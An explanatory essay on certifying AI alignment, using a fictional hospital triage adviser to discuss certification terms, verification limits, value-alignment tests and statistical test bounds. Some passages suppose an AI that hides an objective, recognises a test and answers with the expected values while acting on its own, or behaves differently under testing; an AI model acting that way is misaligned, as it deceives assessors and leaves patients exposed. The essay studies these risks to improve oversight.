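# Certifying AI alignment so that the public and regulators can rely on it

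## What it means to certify that an AI system is aligned

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts according to specified human intentions and values. A certificate of alignment would be a formal statement by an independent body that a named system meets a written standard for alignment. Patients, buyers and regulators, most of whom cannot examine the system themselves, could then rely on the certificate. People already rely on certificates for the energy use of household appliances and for quality management in supply chains. Whether they could do the same for alignment depends on what the certificate covers and what supports it.

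In a fictional example, a hospital's emergency department has a written triage policy for sorting arriving patients by urgency. A vendor offers the hospital an AI adviser that takes the nurse's notes as input and proposes an urgency category, while the nurse still decides. The adviser comes with a certificate that reads "aligned with the hospital's triage policy".

### Alignment, and claims about it

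Most definitions of alignment resemble the one in the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies. The glossary defines alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that this leaves open whose values are the target. A certificate has to specify whose. The fictional certificate names the hospital's policy, though a patient might have preferred a different answer.

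"Intention" is also ambiguous. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), it can mean an explicit instruction, the broader goal behind it, the consequence someone expected, or an outcome they would have endorsed. Suppose the triage policy puts chest pain ahead of a sprained ankle, and the adviser ranks one chest-pain patient lower because the notes suggest a pulled muscle. The adviser has broken the instruction but may have served the goal. Once the patient's outcome is known, people can pick whichever meaning of "intention" suits them. The paper proposes fixing the target in advance and judging the system against it, whatever the outcome. Auditors in other fields also settle the requirements before an audit starts.

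It is therefore useful to make *alignment claims*, meaning checkable statements about how a system behaves or what it aims at. For example, "does not deceive its users in this application" is an alignment claim, but "is aligned" alone is not specific enough to check.

There is a deeper disagreement about which part of a system people are trying to align. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception in which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Competence is then part of alignment, so an adviser that misreads a blood pressure is to that extent misaligned. Other definitions include the system's goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that the common definition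 covers goals and values as well as behaviour. It adds that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice alignment research deals only with behaviour. This is awkward for certification because an assessor may use "aligned" to describe behaviour while the reader of the certificate takes it as a statement about goals.

### Declaration, certification, accreditation

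The vocabulary for certificates is much older and more settled than the vocabulary for alignment. Its standard source is *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that publish technical standards for industry. A *declaration* is a provider's statement that its own product meets the requirements. *Certification* is the same kind of statement from a third party, which must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. If the fictional hospital tested the adviser itself, it would be a second party, and ISO/IEC have no term for a statement it might issue. If a vendor hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, the check is still a first-party one, so the vendor's statement remains a declaration.

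An *assessor* gathers and judges the evidence, and need not be the body that signs the certificate. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), which applies management research on certificates to AI, gives the example of a government agency certifying an AI system based on a consulting firm's assessment. The paper uses "self-certification" for what ISO/IEC call a declaration, and describes it as a conflict of interest that audits and liability rules can sometimes contain. An *audit* is a systematic examination of a developer's systems, records and claims against a standard. *Accreditation* is official recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. It covers only the assessor, so the hospital could learn nothing about the adviser from an accreditation logo on the fictional certificate.

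Two details in the ISO/IEC definitions matter more for alignment than for products such as kettles. First, a statement of conformity gives no legal or contractual guarantee by itself. Second, the definitions distinguish *verification*, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that the adviser matched the policy on last month's test cases, but can only validate the claim that it will still match the policy next winter, which is when the hospital needs it to.

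### Three things a certificate can cover

The same vendor could show the hospital any of these, and a hurried reader might take them for the same thing:

- *The organisation's management.* "The vendor operates a management system for AI that meets standard M."
- *The system's behaviour in a stated use.* "In adult emergency triage at this hospital, version 4 of the adviser proposes the category that the triage policy prescribes, within the error rate in the annex."
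- *The system's aims.* "Version 4 of the adviser pursues the purposes of the triage policy and has no hidden objective that conflicts with them."

Assessors already offer something close to the management and behaviour versions. BSI, the British standards body, certifies organisations' AI management systems. It now also tests finished applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and gives customers an independent evaluation of qualities such as correctness and toxicity (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

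The management statement could be true even on a day when the adviser sends a stroke patient to the back of the queue, because it covers the vendor's procedures and responsibilities. Good procedures make bad products less likely but don't rule them out. The statement is still useful because harm also comes from weak governance and from systems that a company runs only internally, which is why Brundage and colleagues warn against testing one component in isolation and drawing conclusions about the whole.

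The behaviour statement covers what the nurse will see on the screen, but its value depends on how well its boundaries are defined. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue that any claim of alignment in health care should apply to the product (the model together with its further training, guardrails and interface) for a defined health use, population and set of controls. By that reasoning, a certificate for the underlying language model would not carry over to the hospital's adviser.

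The statement about aims is much stronger because it also covers cases that nobody tested. Suppose that training had rewarded the adviser partly for short waiting times. On quiet test days, short waits and correct triage might coincide, and the adviser would match the policy every time. On a crowded night, the two could conflict. The statement about aims would then have been false all along, even though the behaviour statement, limited to conditions like those tested, was true when issued. An aim that a model pursues but does not show in ordinary use or testing is a *hidden objective*, and certifying that a model has none means ruling out something that scientists cannot yet detect with confidence. The behaviour statement would still be needed, because an adviser with impeccable aims can be bad at triage.

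Engineers often argue that a system is safe by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Williams and colleagues sort these arguments by whether they claim that the model is incapable of the harm, that outside controls prevent it, or that developers can trust the model not to cause it even though it could. They write mainly about mental-health chatbots, which can't be shown to be incapable of harm because any system able to hold such a conversation could also handle it badly. Outside controls also fall short, since filters that inspect single messages miss harm that builds up over weeks. Developers therefore have to argue that the model can be trusted, which Williams and colleagues concede is the kind of argument the field is least equipped to make.

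Under one proposal, regulators would ask developers to demonstrate "alignment plausibility". Developers would have to show that a system's written values, its training towards them and its oversight after release are together consistent with good outcomes, and provide evidence that the system conforms to those values in practice. The proposal is modelled on biological plausibility, the account of a causal pathway that makers of new health products already have to give. Its proponents admit that alignment has no science as deep as the physiology and pharmacology behind biological plausibility, but they want the requirement now to push developers into building that science. This seems a reasonable demand on developers. Unlike the fictional certificate, one issued on this basis ought to include the word "plausibly".

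### Why outsiders want certificates

The vendor knows how it trained the adviser, which tests the adviser failed along the way and what changed afterwards, while the hospital has only seen a demonstration. Economists call this gap *information asymmetry*, and Cihon and colleagues build their case for AI certification on it. The gap makes it hard for a buyer to choose a good supplier and to check later whether the supplier keeps its promises.

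Some qualities of a product, which the study calls *credence attributes*, show up only over many observations. If the adviser slightly underrates the urgency of older women's symptoms, no single nurse is likely to notice, but an assessor with records from twenty hospitals might. Other qualities, which the study calls *Potemkin attributes*, are invisible from outside however long anyone looks, such as whether the vendor tested the adviser rigorously before release. An assessor with access can examine both kinds and pass on the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues argue that full publication would not be an adequate substitute, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

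Certificates should also give developers a reason to meet a standard, because they can get credit for meeting it and risk exposure for missing it. Without outside checks, careful developers can be at a disadvantage because they pay for safety work while careless ones make the same claims for less, a pattern known as *adverse selection*. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US federal agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, puts the burden of proof on those who release AI systems, for as long as the systems are in use. In NTIA's view, a voluntary certification regime could help buyers choose between systems if it is rigorous and independent enough.

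All of this assumes that the developer already knows what the assessor is trying to establish. This is mostly true for the developer's management and the model's tested behaviour, but it may not be true for the model's aims. A developer that cannot say what goals its model has knows little more about them than the hospital does. An assessor would then have to find out what the goals are, which is closer to research than to inspection.

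### The chain of reliance

The hospital can rely on the certificate only if five conditions hold: the standard covers what the hospital cares about, the evidence shows that the adviser meets the standard, the assessor is honest and competent, the hospital's staff understand what the certificate means, and the adviser has not changed since the assessment. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. As a hypothetical example, if each condition had an independent 95% chance of holding, all five would hold about 77% of the time.

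A standard can fail to serve its purpose even when everyone complies with it, a problem Cihon and colleagues call *means-ends decoupling*. Williams and colleagues cite a well-known case from medicine, in which health systems used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need and got racially biased results. A certificate that such a system predicted costs accurately could have been correct even though the results were biased.

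*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that evidence should be more stringent when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. By this rule, an adviser that ranks chest pains needs more evidence behind it than software that drafts discharge letters. The paper mentions a failure probability of one in a billion as an analogy but sets no such number for alignment, which lacks the base rates and well-defined failure modes to support one. Evidence also varies in how much it depends on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the developer supplies to audits that could rule out material deception by the developer. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, so a certificate issued today would rest partly on trust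 in the developer.

A dishonest or incompetent assessor can certify a system that does not meet the standard, which is called *false certification*. The management literature recommends using qualified independent assessors who collect their own evidence, and repeating the assessment. Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways of paying auditors so that they depend less on the firms they audit. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

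People can misunderstand a certificate even when nobody has lied to them. Financial auditors have long faced this problem, which they call the *expectations gap*. The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor's mandate is narrower. A triage nurse makes the same kind of mistake if she takes "aligned with policy" to mean "safe to follow".

Last, the adviser has to remain as it was when it was certified. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to state explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. ISO/IEC use the term *surveillance* for the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid, and *suspension* and *withdrawal* for what can happen to the certificate when those checks go badly. Software updates are the most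 obvious way for a certificate to go out of date, but the hospital could also revise its triage policy, which would make the certificate out of date even if nobody had changed the adviser.

### What the hospital would need to know

The six words on the fictional certificate name a target and little else. Before relying on them the hospital would want answers to at least these questions:

- Which edition of the triage policy did the assessor use, and did the assessor check agreement with its wording or with its purpose?
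- Does "aligned" refer to the adviser's behaviour or to its aims?
- Did the assessor examine the underlying model or the adviser as the hospital will install it, and for which patients? Children, for instance?
- On how many cases does the conclusion rest, and in which direction did the adviser err? Rating a heart attack too low is a worse mistake than rating a sprain too high.
- Who chose the cases, and could the adviser have met them in training?
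- Who paid the assessor, who accredited it, and what did the vendor decline to show?
- What result would have led the assessor to refuse the certificate, and has it ever refused one?
- Which changes, to the adviser or to the policy, end the certificate's validity, and who has to tell the hospital?
- If the certificate proves wrong and a patient comes to harm, who answers for it?

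## What can be proved about alignment

Tests show how a system behaved on the inputs someone tried, while a mathematical proof can also cover the inputs nobody tried. For example, computer scientists can prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order without running it on every list. A similar proof about the fictional triage adviser would be very strong support for a certificate. It would need a precise description of the adviser, a precise statement of the property it should have, and a derivation showing that the property follows from the description. The vendor already has the description, which consists of the adviser's program and its *weights*, the numbers set by training. The statement of the property and the derivation are harder to get.

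### Why there is no general alignment checker

No procedure can take any computer program and any claim about its alignment and always finish with a correct yes or no. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

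The reason is that, as Alan Turing showed in 1936, no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a vendor had a perfect checker for the claim "follows the triage policy". For any program P, someone could build an adviser that first runs P and gives correct triage advice only after P has stopped. If P stops, the adviser follows the policy. If P runs forever, the adviser never gives advice and so does not follow the policy. The checker's verdict on the adviser would therefore reveal whether P stops, for every P, which contradicts Turing's result.

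Rice's theorem still allows proofs about a particular program, especially one written with the proof in mind. It also applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) acknowledges that deployed language models fall strictly outside the theorem, because they read a limited amount of text at a time and calculate with limited precision. In principle, a checker could run such a model on every possible input. But a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of 100 fragments, so a practical checker has to reason about the network's structure instead.

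That reasoning can take far too long. Many neural networks consist of *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) nodes, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is *NP-complete*. Anyone who has an input that breaks the property can confirm this quickly by running the network on it. But no known method can quickly find such an input, or prove that there is none, for every network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

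A general checker for ReLU networks over a bounded range of inputs is possible, but on some networks it would take too long to be practical. Once we fix which nodes are on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods handle easily. But a network with n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, may be harder to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin that verifying simple properties of one simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. All these results describe the worst case, the hardest systems in a class, and developers can choose to build systems that are easier to verify.

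### The trilemma

Agarwal applies these limits directly to certification. In the paper's terms, a verification procedure takes an AI system and returns either "aligned" or "unaligned". An ideal procedure would have three properties:

- *Soundness*: every system that the procedure certifies really is aligned, so false certification never happens.
- *Completeness*: the procedure certifies every system that really is aligned, and the certificate holds for all possible inputs. An earlier version of the paper called this *generality*.
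- *Tractability*: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights in the system, so the procedure stays usable as systems get bigger.

According to the trilemma, no procedure can have all three. Each pair is achievable:

| Pair | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | An exact solver, applied to a network over a bounded range of inputs | On some networks it takes exponentially long |
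| Sound and tractable | A tool that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs | It certifies behaviour on only some of the inputs |
| Complete and tractable | A pass mark on some measurable score | Misaligned systems can reach the pass mark |

Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in the bottom row, including benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, though they fit it only loosely. The paper counts a pass mark as complete because every system that reaches the mark passes, but an aligned system that scored badly would still fail, whereas a procedure that certifies every system is complete beyond dispute.

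Two arguments support the trilemma. One is the computational difficulty described above. The other is that a checker has limited information, because a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems might agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between the two. A checker that never tries a number in that gap must either certify both systems, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete.

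The information argument is a good one against certifying a system from outside, where a checker can only try inputs, but it doesn't apply to an assessor who can inspect the system's internals. Under Agarwal's own definition, the procedure receives the whole system, including its weights, and a checker that reads the threshold and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast.

The paper's experiment has a similar problem. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden nodes to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs, then applied *interval bound propagation*, which starts from a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the outputs. The method certified regions of up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002, so it gave no certificate. Agarwal takes this to confirm the information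 argument, but interval bound propagation works from the weights and tests no individual inputs. Its bounds are loose because it ignores how the nodes depend on one another, and an exact solver could probably determine whether such a small network has the property. The network also scored only 95% on a grid of test points, so it may have violated the property somewhere, in which case refusing the certificate was correct.

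The computational argument is stronger, although Agarwal overstates it by claiming that every non-trivial alignment property is hard to check. For example, "gives the right category for this one patient" is non-trivial, but anyone can check it by running the adviser once. Katz and colleagues' result does support a more modest trilemma. If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure is both sound and complete for all ReLU networks and all simple claims about ranges of inputs.

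A regulator may not need completeness, which means never rejecting an aligned system. The regulator could reasonably reject a system because its developer failed to show that it was aligned. Developers would then have a reason to build systems that a sound and fast procedure can certify, but some good systems would stay off the market. A procedure that rejects everything is also sound and fast, so it matters how many useful systems can pass and for what range of inputs. Agarwal names this as the main open problem and asks that any safety claim specify which of the three properties it gives up and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover.

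The current version of the paper defines alignment purely by behaviour, meaning by which outputs follow which inputs. The earlier version also assumed that two networks with identical behaviour could differ in alignment, and based a third barrier on relabelling neurons. Swapping two hidden nodes along with all their connections reorders a network's weights without changing its outputs. It is hard to see how that could change the system's objective, and the assumption conflicted with the behavioural definition that Rice's theorem requires. The May 2026 revision dropped the assumption. Under the remaining definition, a hidden objective counts only if some input would make it affect an output. That seems acceptable for a certificate, since an objective that could never affect an output could not hurt a patient through the adviser's advice.

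### A driving test for values

An assessor could try to certify the adviser's aims by asking about them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a "driver's test", a short set of questions that shows whether a robot or other automated agent shares a human's values.

They represent the human's values as a *reward function*, which gives every state of the world a score. The value of a way of acting, from a given state onwards, is the total score it can expect to collect, with later scores counting for less. Write Best(s) for the highest value that anyone could achieve from state s, and Robot(s) for the value that the robot achieves from there, both by the human's scoring. The robot is *ε-value aligned* if

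Best(s) − Robot(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Alignment is exact when ε is zero. Because the condition covers every state, an adviser that does well on average but badly on crowded nights fails it. The definition makes competence part of alignment, since a robot with the right values but poor judgement would also lose value.

A short test is possible if the robot is *rational*, meaning it always picks the actions that score best under its own reward function, and if that function is a weighted sum of features the human also uses. The robot's values are then a list of weights, and each answer it gives narrows the possible weights.

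Suppose the triage adviser judges plans for running the queue only by the minutes they save for urgent patients, with positive weight w₁, and for everyone else, with positive weight w₂. An examiner asks it to choose between plans A and B. Compared with B, plan A saves urgent patients two minutes but makes the others wait one minute longer, a feature difference of (2, −1). If the adviser prefers A, then 2w₁ − w₂ > 0, so w₁/w₂ is above 1/2. The examiner then offers plans C and D. Compared with D, plan C makes urgent patients wait one minute longer but saves the others three, a difference of (−1, 3). If the adviser prefers C, then −w₁ + 3w₂ > 0, so w₁/w₂ is below 3. After these two answers, the examiner knows that the adviser gives an urgent patient's minute between half and three times the weight of anyone else's.

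Whether two questions are enough depends on the choices the adviser will face at work. Suppose the hospital's ratio is 2 and the adviser's is 2.5, so the adviser passes. A plan that would delay urgent patients by four minutes and save the others nine is worth accepting by the hospital's weights (−4 × 2 + 9 = 1) but not by the adviser's (−4 × 2.5 + 9 = −1). If choices like this can occur, the examiner also has to ask about them.

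Brown and colleagues work out in advance which comparisons matter in a given environment. In each state, they compare each action the human considers best with every inferior one, and each comparison gives an inequality like the ones above. A robot whose weights satisfy all of them never chooses an action that the human considers inferior. The examiner can leave out the many inequalities that follow from others. The inequalities have to be strict, because a robot with all its weights at zero rates every action equally, so it would pass a test that accepted ties and could then choose any action.

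In a small simulated world where a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two preference questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. In a driving simulation with preferences from a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study used preferences from real people, and the resulting test was right 72% of the time. There is also a proof that two queries can settle ε-value alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states and rewards. These queries are unusual, though, because the examiner designs the environments and sees everything the robot would do in each.

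If the examiner can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acted well in some state might act differently the next time. Asking the robot for its preferences avoids this problem by assuming that it answers truthfully. An adviser that recognised the test could answer with the hospital's weights and then triage patients with its own. The assumption of shared features is also strong for language models, whose goals scientists barely understand. The mathematics still helps an assessor choose good questions, but the test assumes that the system reports its values honestly, so it can't be used as evidence against a hidden objective.

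### Proofs over a bounded range of inputs

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a good example of what proof can do for a real network. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because that was large for certified aircraft hardware, engineers developed a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for neural networks, because a dangerous input could lie between any two tested ones.

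Their solver, Reluplex, looks for an input that would break a stated property. It starts with a trial solution in which some nodes violate the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It considers a node's "on" and "off" cases separately only if that node needs repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes this way was often enough to settle the rest, which made a 300-node network manageable despite its 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns.

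The solver proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing, and it ran out of time on the remaining four. It found a counterexample to another property, an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

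In one of the failures, the property was stricter than necessary. The researchers had required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated this. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an assessor who enforced the property would have rejected acceptable networks. A property that is too weak would be harder to notice because the proof would succeed.

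The solver rounds its numbers as it calculates, so its results were not fully guaranteed mathematically. The proofs cover the advice, not whether following it avoids a collision. The solver could show that small changes to one particular input leave the advice unchanged, but it could show this for all inputs at once only on small networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

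The triage adviser would be much harder to prove things about. ACAS Xu's networks take five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and "directly ahead" is easy to express in those terms. The adviser's input is a nurse's free text, and nobody has a formula for the set of notes that describe a heart attack. A vendor could prove a property of a numerical part of the adviser, for instance that lower blood oxygen, with all other inputs unchanged, never leads to a less urgent category. A hospital could rely on that proof, but it would fall far short of showing that the adviser is aligned with the triage policy.

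### Guarantees built in from the start

Some researchers would rather design AI systems so that proofs about them are possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of such approaches, each with three components. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave, a *safety specification* defines what is acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can be incomplete, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

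For the triage adviser, the world model would have to describe how patients deteriorate while they wait and how nurses respond to advice. If it left out nurses who stop questioning the adviser after a month, the guarantee could be formally correct but of little use to patients. A hospital would therefore have to trust the people who built the world model instead of the people who built the adviser. This could still be an improvement, since outside experts can read and criticise a world model more easily than billions of weights.

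ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, has funded work along these lines since 2024 in its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to contain the risks of other AI systems, with safety guarantees comparable to those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand, moved that strand's £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first application.

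In practice, the programme now concentrates on proving things about what AI systems produce, such as software, hardware designs and plans. This avoids many of the difficulties described above. An untrusted AI can search for a proof by any means, because a small, trusted program then checks every step. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and the AI's aims in writing it do not matter. One precedent is seL4, an operating system core with a formal proof of correctness. In a US military research programme called HACMS, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs have historically required far more effort as systems grew, but Ammann expects AI to change this.

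The revised thesis lists triage workflows among its possible later applications. One of its designs would produce a planning tool whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. Another combines a main controller, a monitor and a simple backup controller, and certifies how the combination behaves. A hospital could use the same idea by putting a fixed rule after the adviser, so that nobody with chest pain and low blood pressure ever gets a category below "urgent", whatever the adviser proposes. If the two signs arrive as structured data, proving that the rule works takes a few lines and requires no knowledge of the adviser's aims. The proof covers only the cases that the rule mentions, and its value depends on someone having chosen the right rule. Ammann expects human scrutiny to concentrate on specifications and assumptions as proving gets easier. The proof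 must also apply to the system that the hospital actually installed, and Ammann treats establishing this as an open research problem.

Formal guarantees for applications built on language models already exist, but they can depend on restrictive conditions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents 22 types of certificate whose underlying mathematics a computer has checked. One type concerns how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The proof is sound, but the inequality it depends on held for 98–100% of long paragraphs in the study and only 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble. A hospital would therefore want to know how often the inequality holds for text like its nurses' notes.

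### Whether restricted guarantees are enough

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that developers cannot guarantee alignment in open-ended use, even after everyone has agreed on a target. Besides the complexity of verification, the paper points to limits on monitoring a system in use. It cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no procedure can decide, for sufficiently expressive systems, whether an action will cause harm, and work by Ball and colleagues (2026) that constructs language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training does not guarantee alignment either, because it rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want and the system has to generalise from a finite number of examples.

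The paper concedes that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, such as confining an agent to a list of approved actions. None of the impossibility results applies to the ACAS Xu proofs, seL4 or the fixed rule for chest pain, because each restricts the inputs, the property or the design of the system. The paper objects to guaranteed-safe AI on the grounds that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. That objection is fair, and it gives a hospital a reason to ask for the assumptions in writing. "Not solvable" in the title therefore means "not solvable in general", which is a much stronger objection to a certificate with no stated scope than to one that names its conditions.

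Two further arguments in the paper do apply to restricted guarantees. One is that rare failures add up. If an adviser made a dangerous error once in a million patients and saw 20 million patients a year, it would make about 20 such errors annually. A health service might accept that if nurses working alone made more. The other is that some failures can spread, for example by copying themselves, and the paper is more persuasive about systems where this can happen. Triage errors don't copy themselves, but every hospital that used the same adviser would share its blind spots.

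The other argument is that alignment does not *compose*, meaning that systems that are each aligned can behave badly together. The paper supports this with several experiments on groups of AI agents, though it notes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. *CAGE* (2026) proves that safety certificates can also fail to compose. It considers AI agents that act on information returned by other software, where a number may be slightly off and a category may be wrong. An action can be safe under every possible error in the number alone, and under every possible error in the category alone, but unsafe when both are wrong.

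Proving that an AI agent is safe under each of two errors separately does not prove that it is safe when both occur. In a made-up example, the limit for a drug is 100 mg, or 80 mg for patients with weak kidneys. An agent is about to approve a dose for a patient whose record lists the dose as 75 mg and the kidneys as normal. The recorded dose may be off by up to 10 mg, and the kidney entry may be wrong. If only the dose is wrong, the patient gets at most 85 mg, which is below the limit of 100. If only the kidney entry is wrong, the patient gets 75 mg, which is below the limit of 80. If both are wrong, the patient could get 85 mg against a limit of 80. Two certificates, one for each kind of error, would both be correct, but a hospital that relied on them could still harm the patient. To rule this out, the assessor has to prove safety for both errors together.

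## What a finite set of tests can support, and for which system

Nobody can yet prove that the fictional triage adviser follows the hospital's policy, so a certificate for it would have to rest mostly on tests. Suppose an assessor gives the adviser 3,000 patient notes whose correct categories experts have agreed on, and it gets every one right. An adviser that makes a dangerous mistake every week could do the same with a little luck.

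### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the adviser fails on a case drawn at random. It then gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

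After 3,000 test cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a department that sees 50,000 patients a year could get 50 wrong recommendations. The 0.1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. To lower the limit to one in a million, the assessor would need about 3 million cases without a failure.

The ceiling also applies only to the failure rate averaged across all patients. If 60 of the 3,000 notes describe heart attacks and the system passes all 60, its failure rate among heart-attack patients, the group the hospital worries about most, could still be as high as about 5%.

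Requiring zero failures can also reject good advisers. An adviser that fails once in 10,000 cases has a failure rate one-tenth of the 0.1% limit, but it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. The assessor can reduce this risk by running more tests and allowing up to two failures. Two failures or fewer in about 6,300 cases support the same 0.1% limit, and the good adviser would pass that test 97% of the time.

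Measuring a low failure rate precisely takes far more cases than setting an upper bound on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that fails once in 100,000 cases. A run of 300,000 cases without a failure would support an upper bound at that level, but estimating the rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million cases.

Engineers worked out this limit long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours of flight, which is more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for some time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, an observer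 should expect only about even odds that it will run as long again without failing. For the adviser, 3,000 cases without a failure would mean about even odds of getting through the next 3,000 patients, or about three weeks, without one.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the hospital's patients, and that the assessor recognises every failure.

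Test cases are not independent when an assessor makes many of them from a few originals. Suppose the 3,000 notes are rewordings of 30 patients' notes, and the adviser tends to get all versions of a patient's note right or all of them wrong. The test then has closer to 30 independent cases, and the ceiling is about 10%. Kim and colleagues found strong clustering of this kind when they varied the names and numbers in school maths problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. An assessor who varied everything except that fraction would have seen almost only failures if it was fixed at 2/7, and would have missed most of the failures if it was fixed at another value.

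The second assumption fails when test notes differ from nurses' notes. Researchers might write full sentences where nurses use abbreviations, or collect cases in summer although the hospital needs the adviser for the flu season. Small differences can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the models, and found that the probability of a harmful answer could shift by several orders of magnitude. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test.

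The assessor also has to use the same settings as the hospital. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same note can get different advice each time. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model always picked the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it chose partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Most of those requests would look safe to an assessor who tried each one once.

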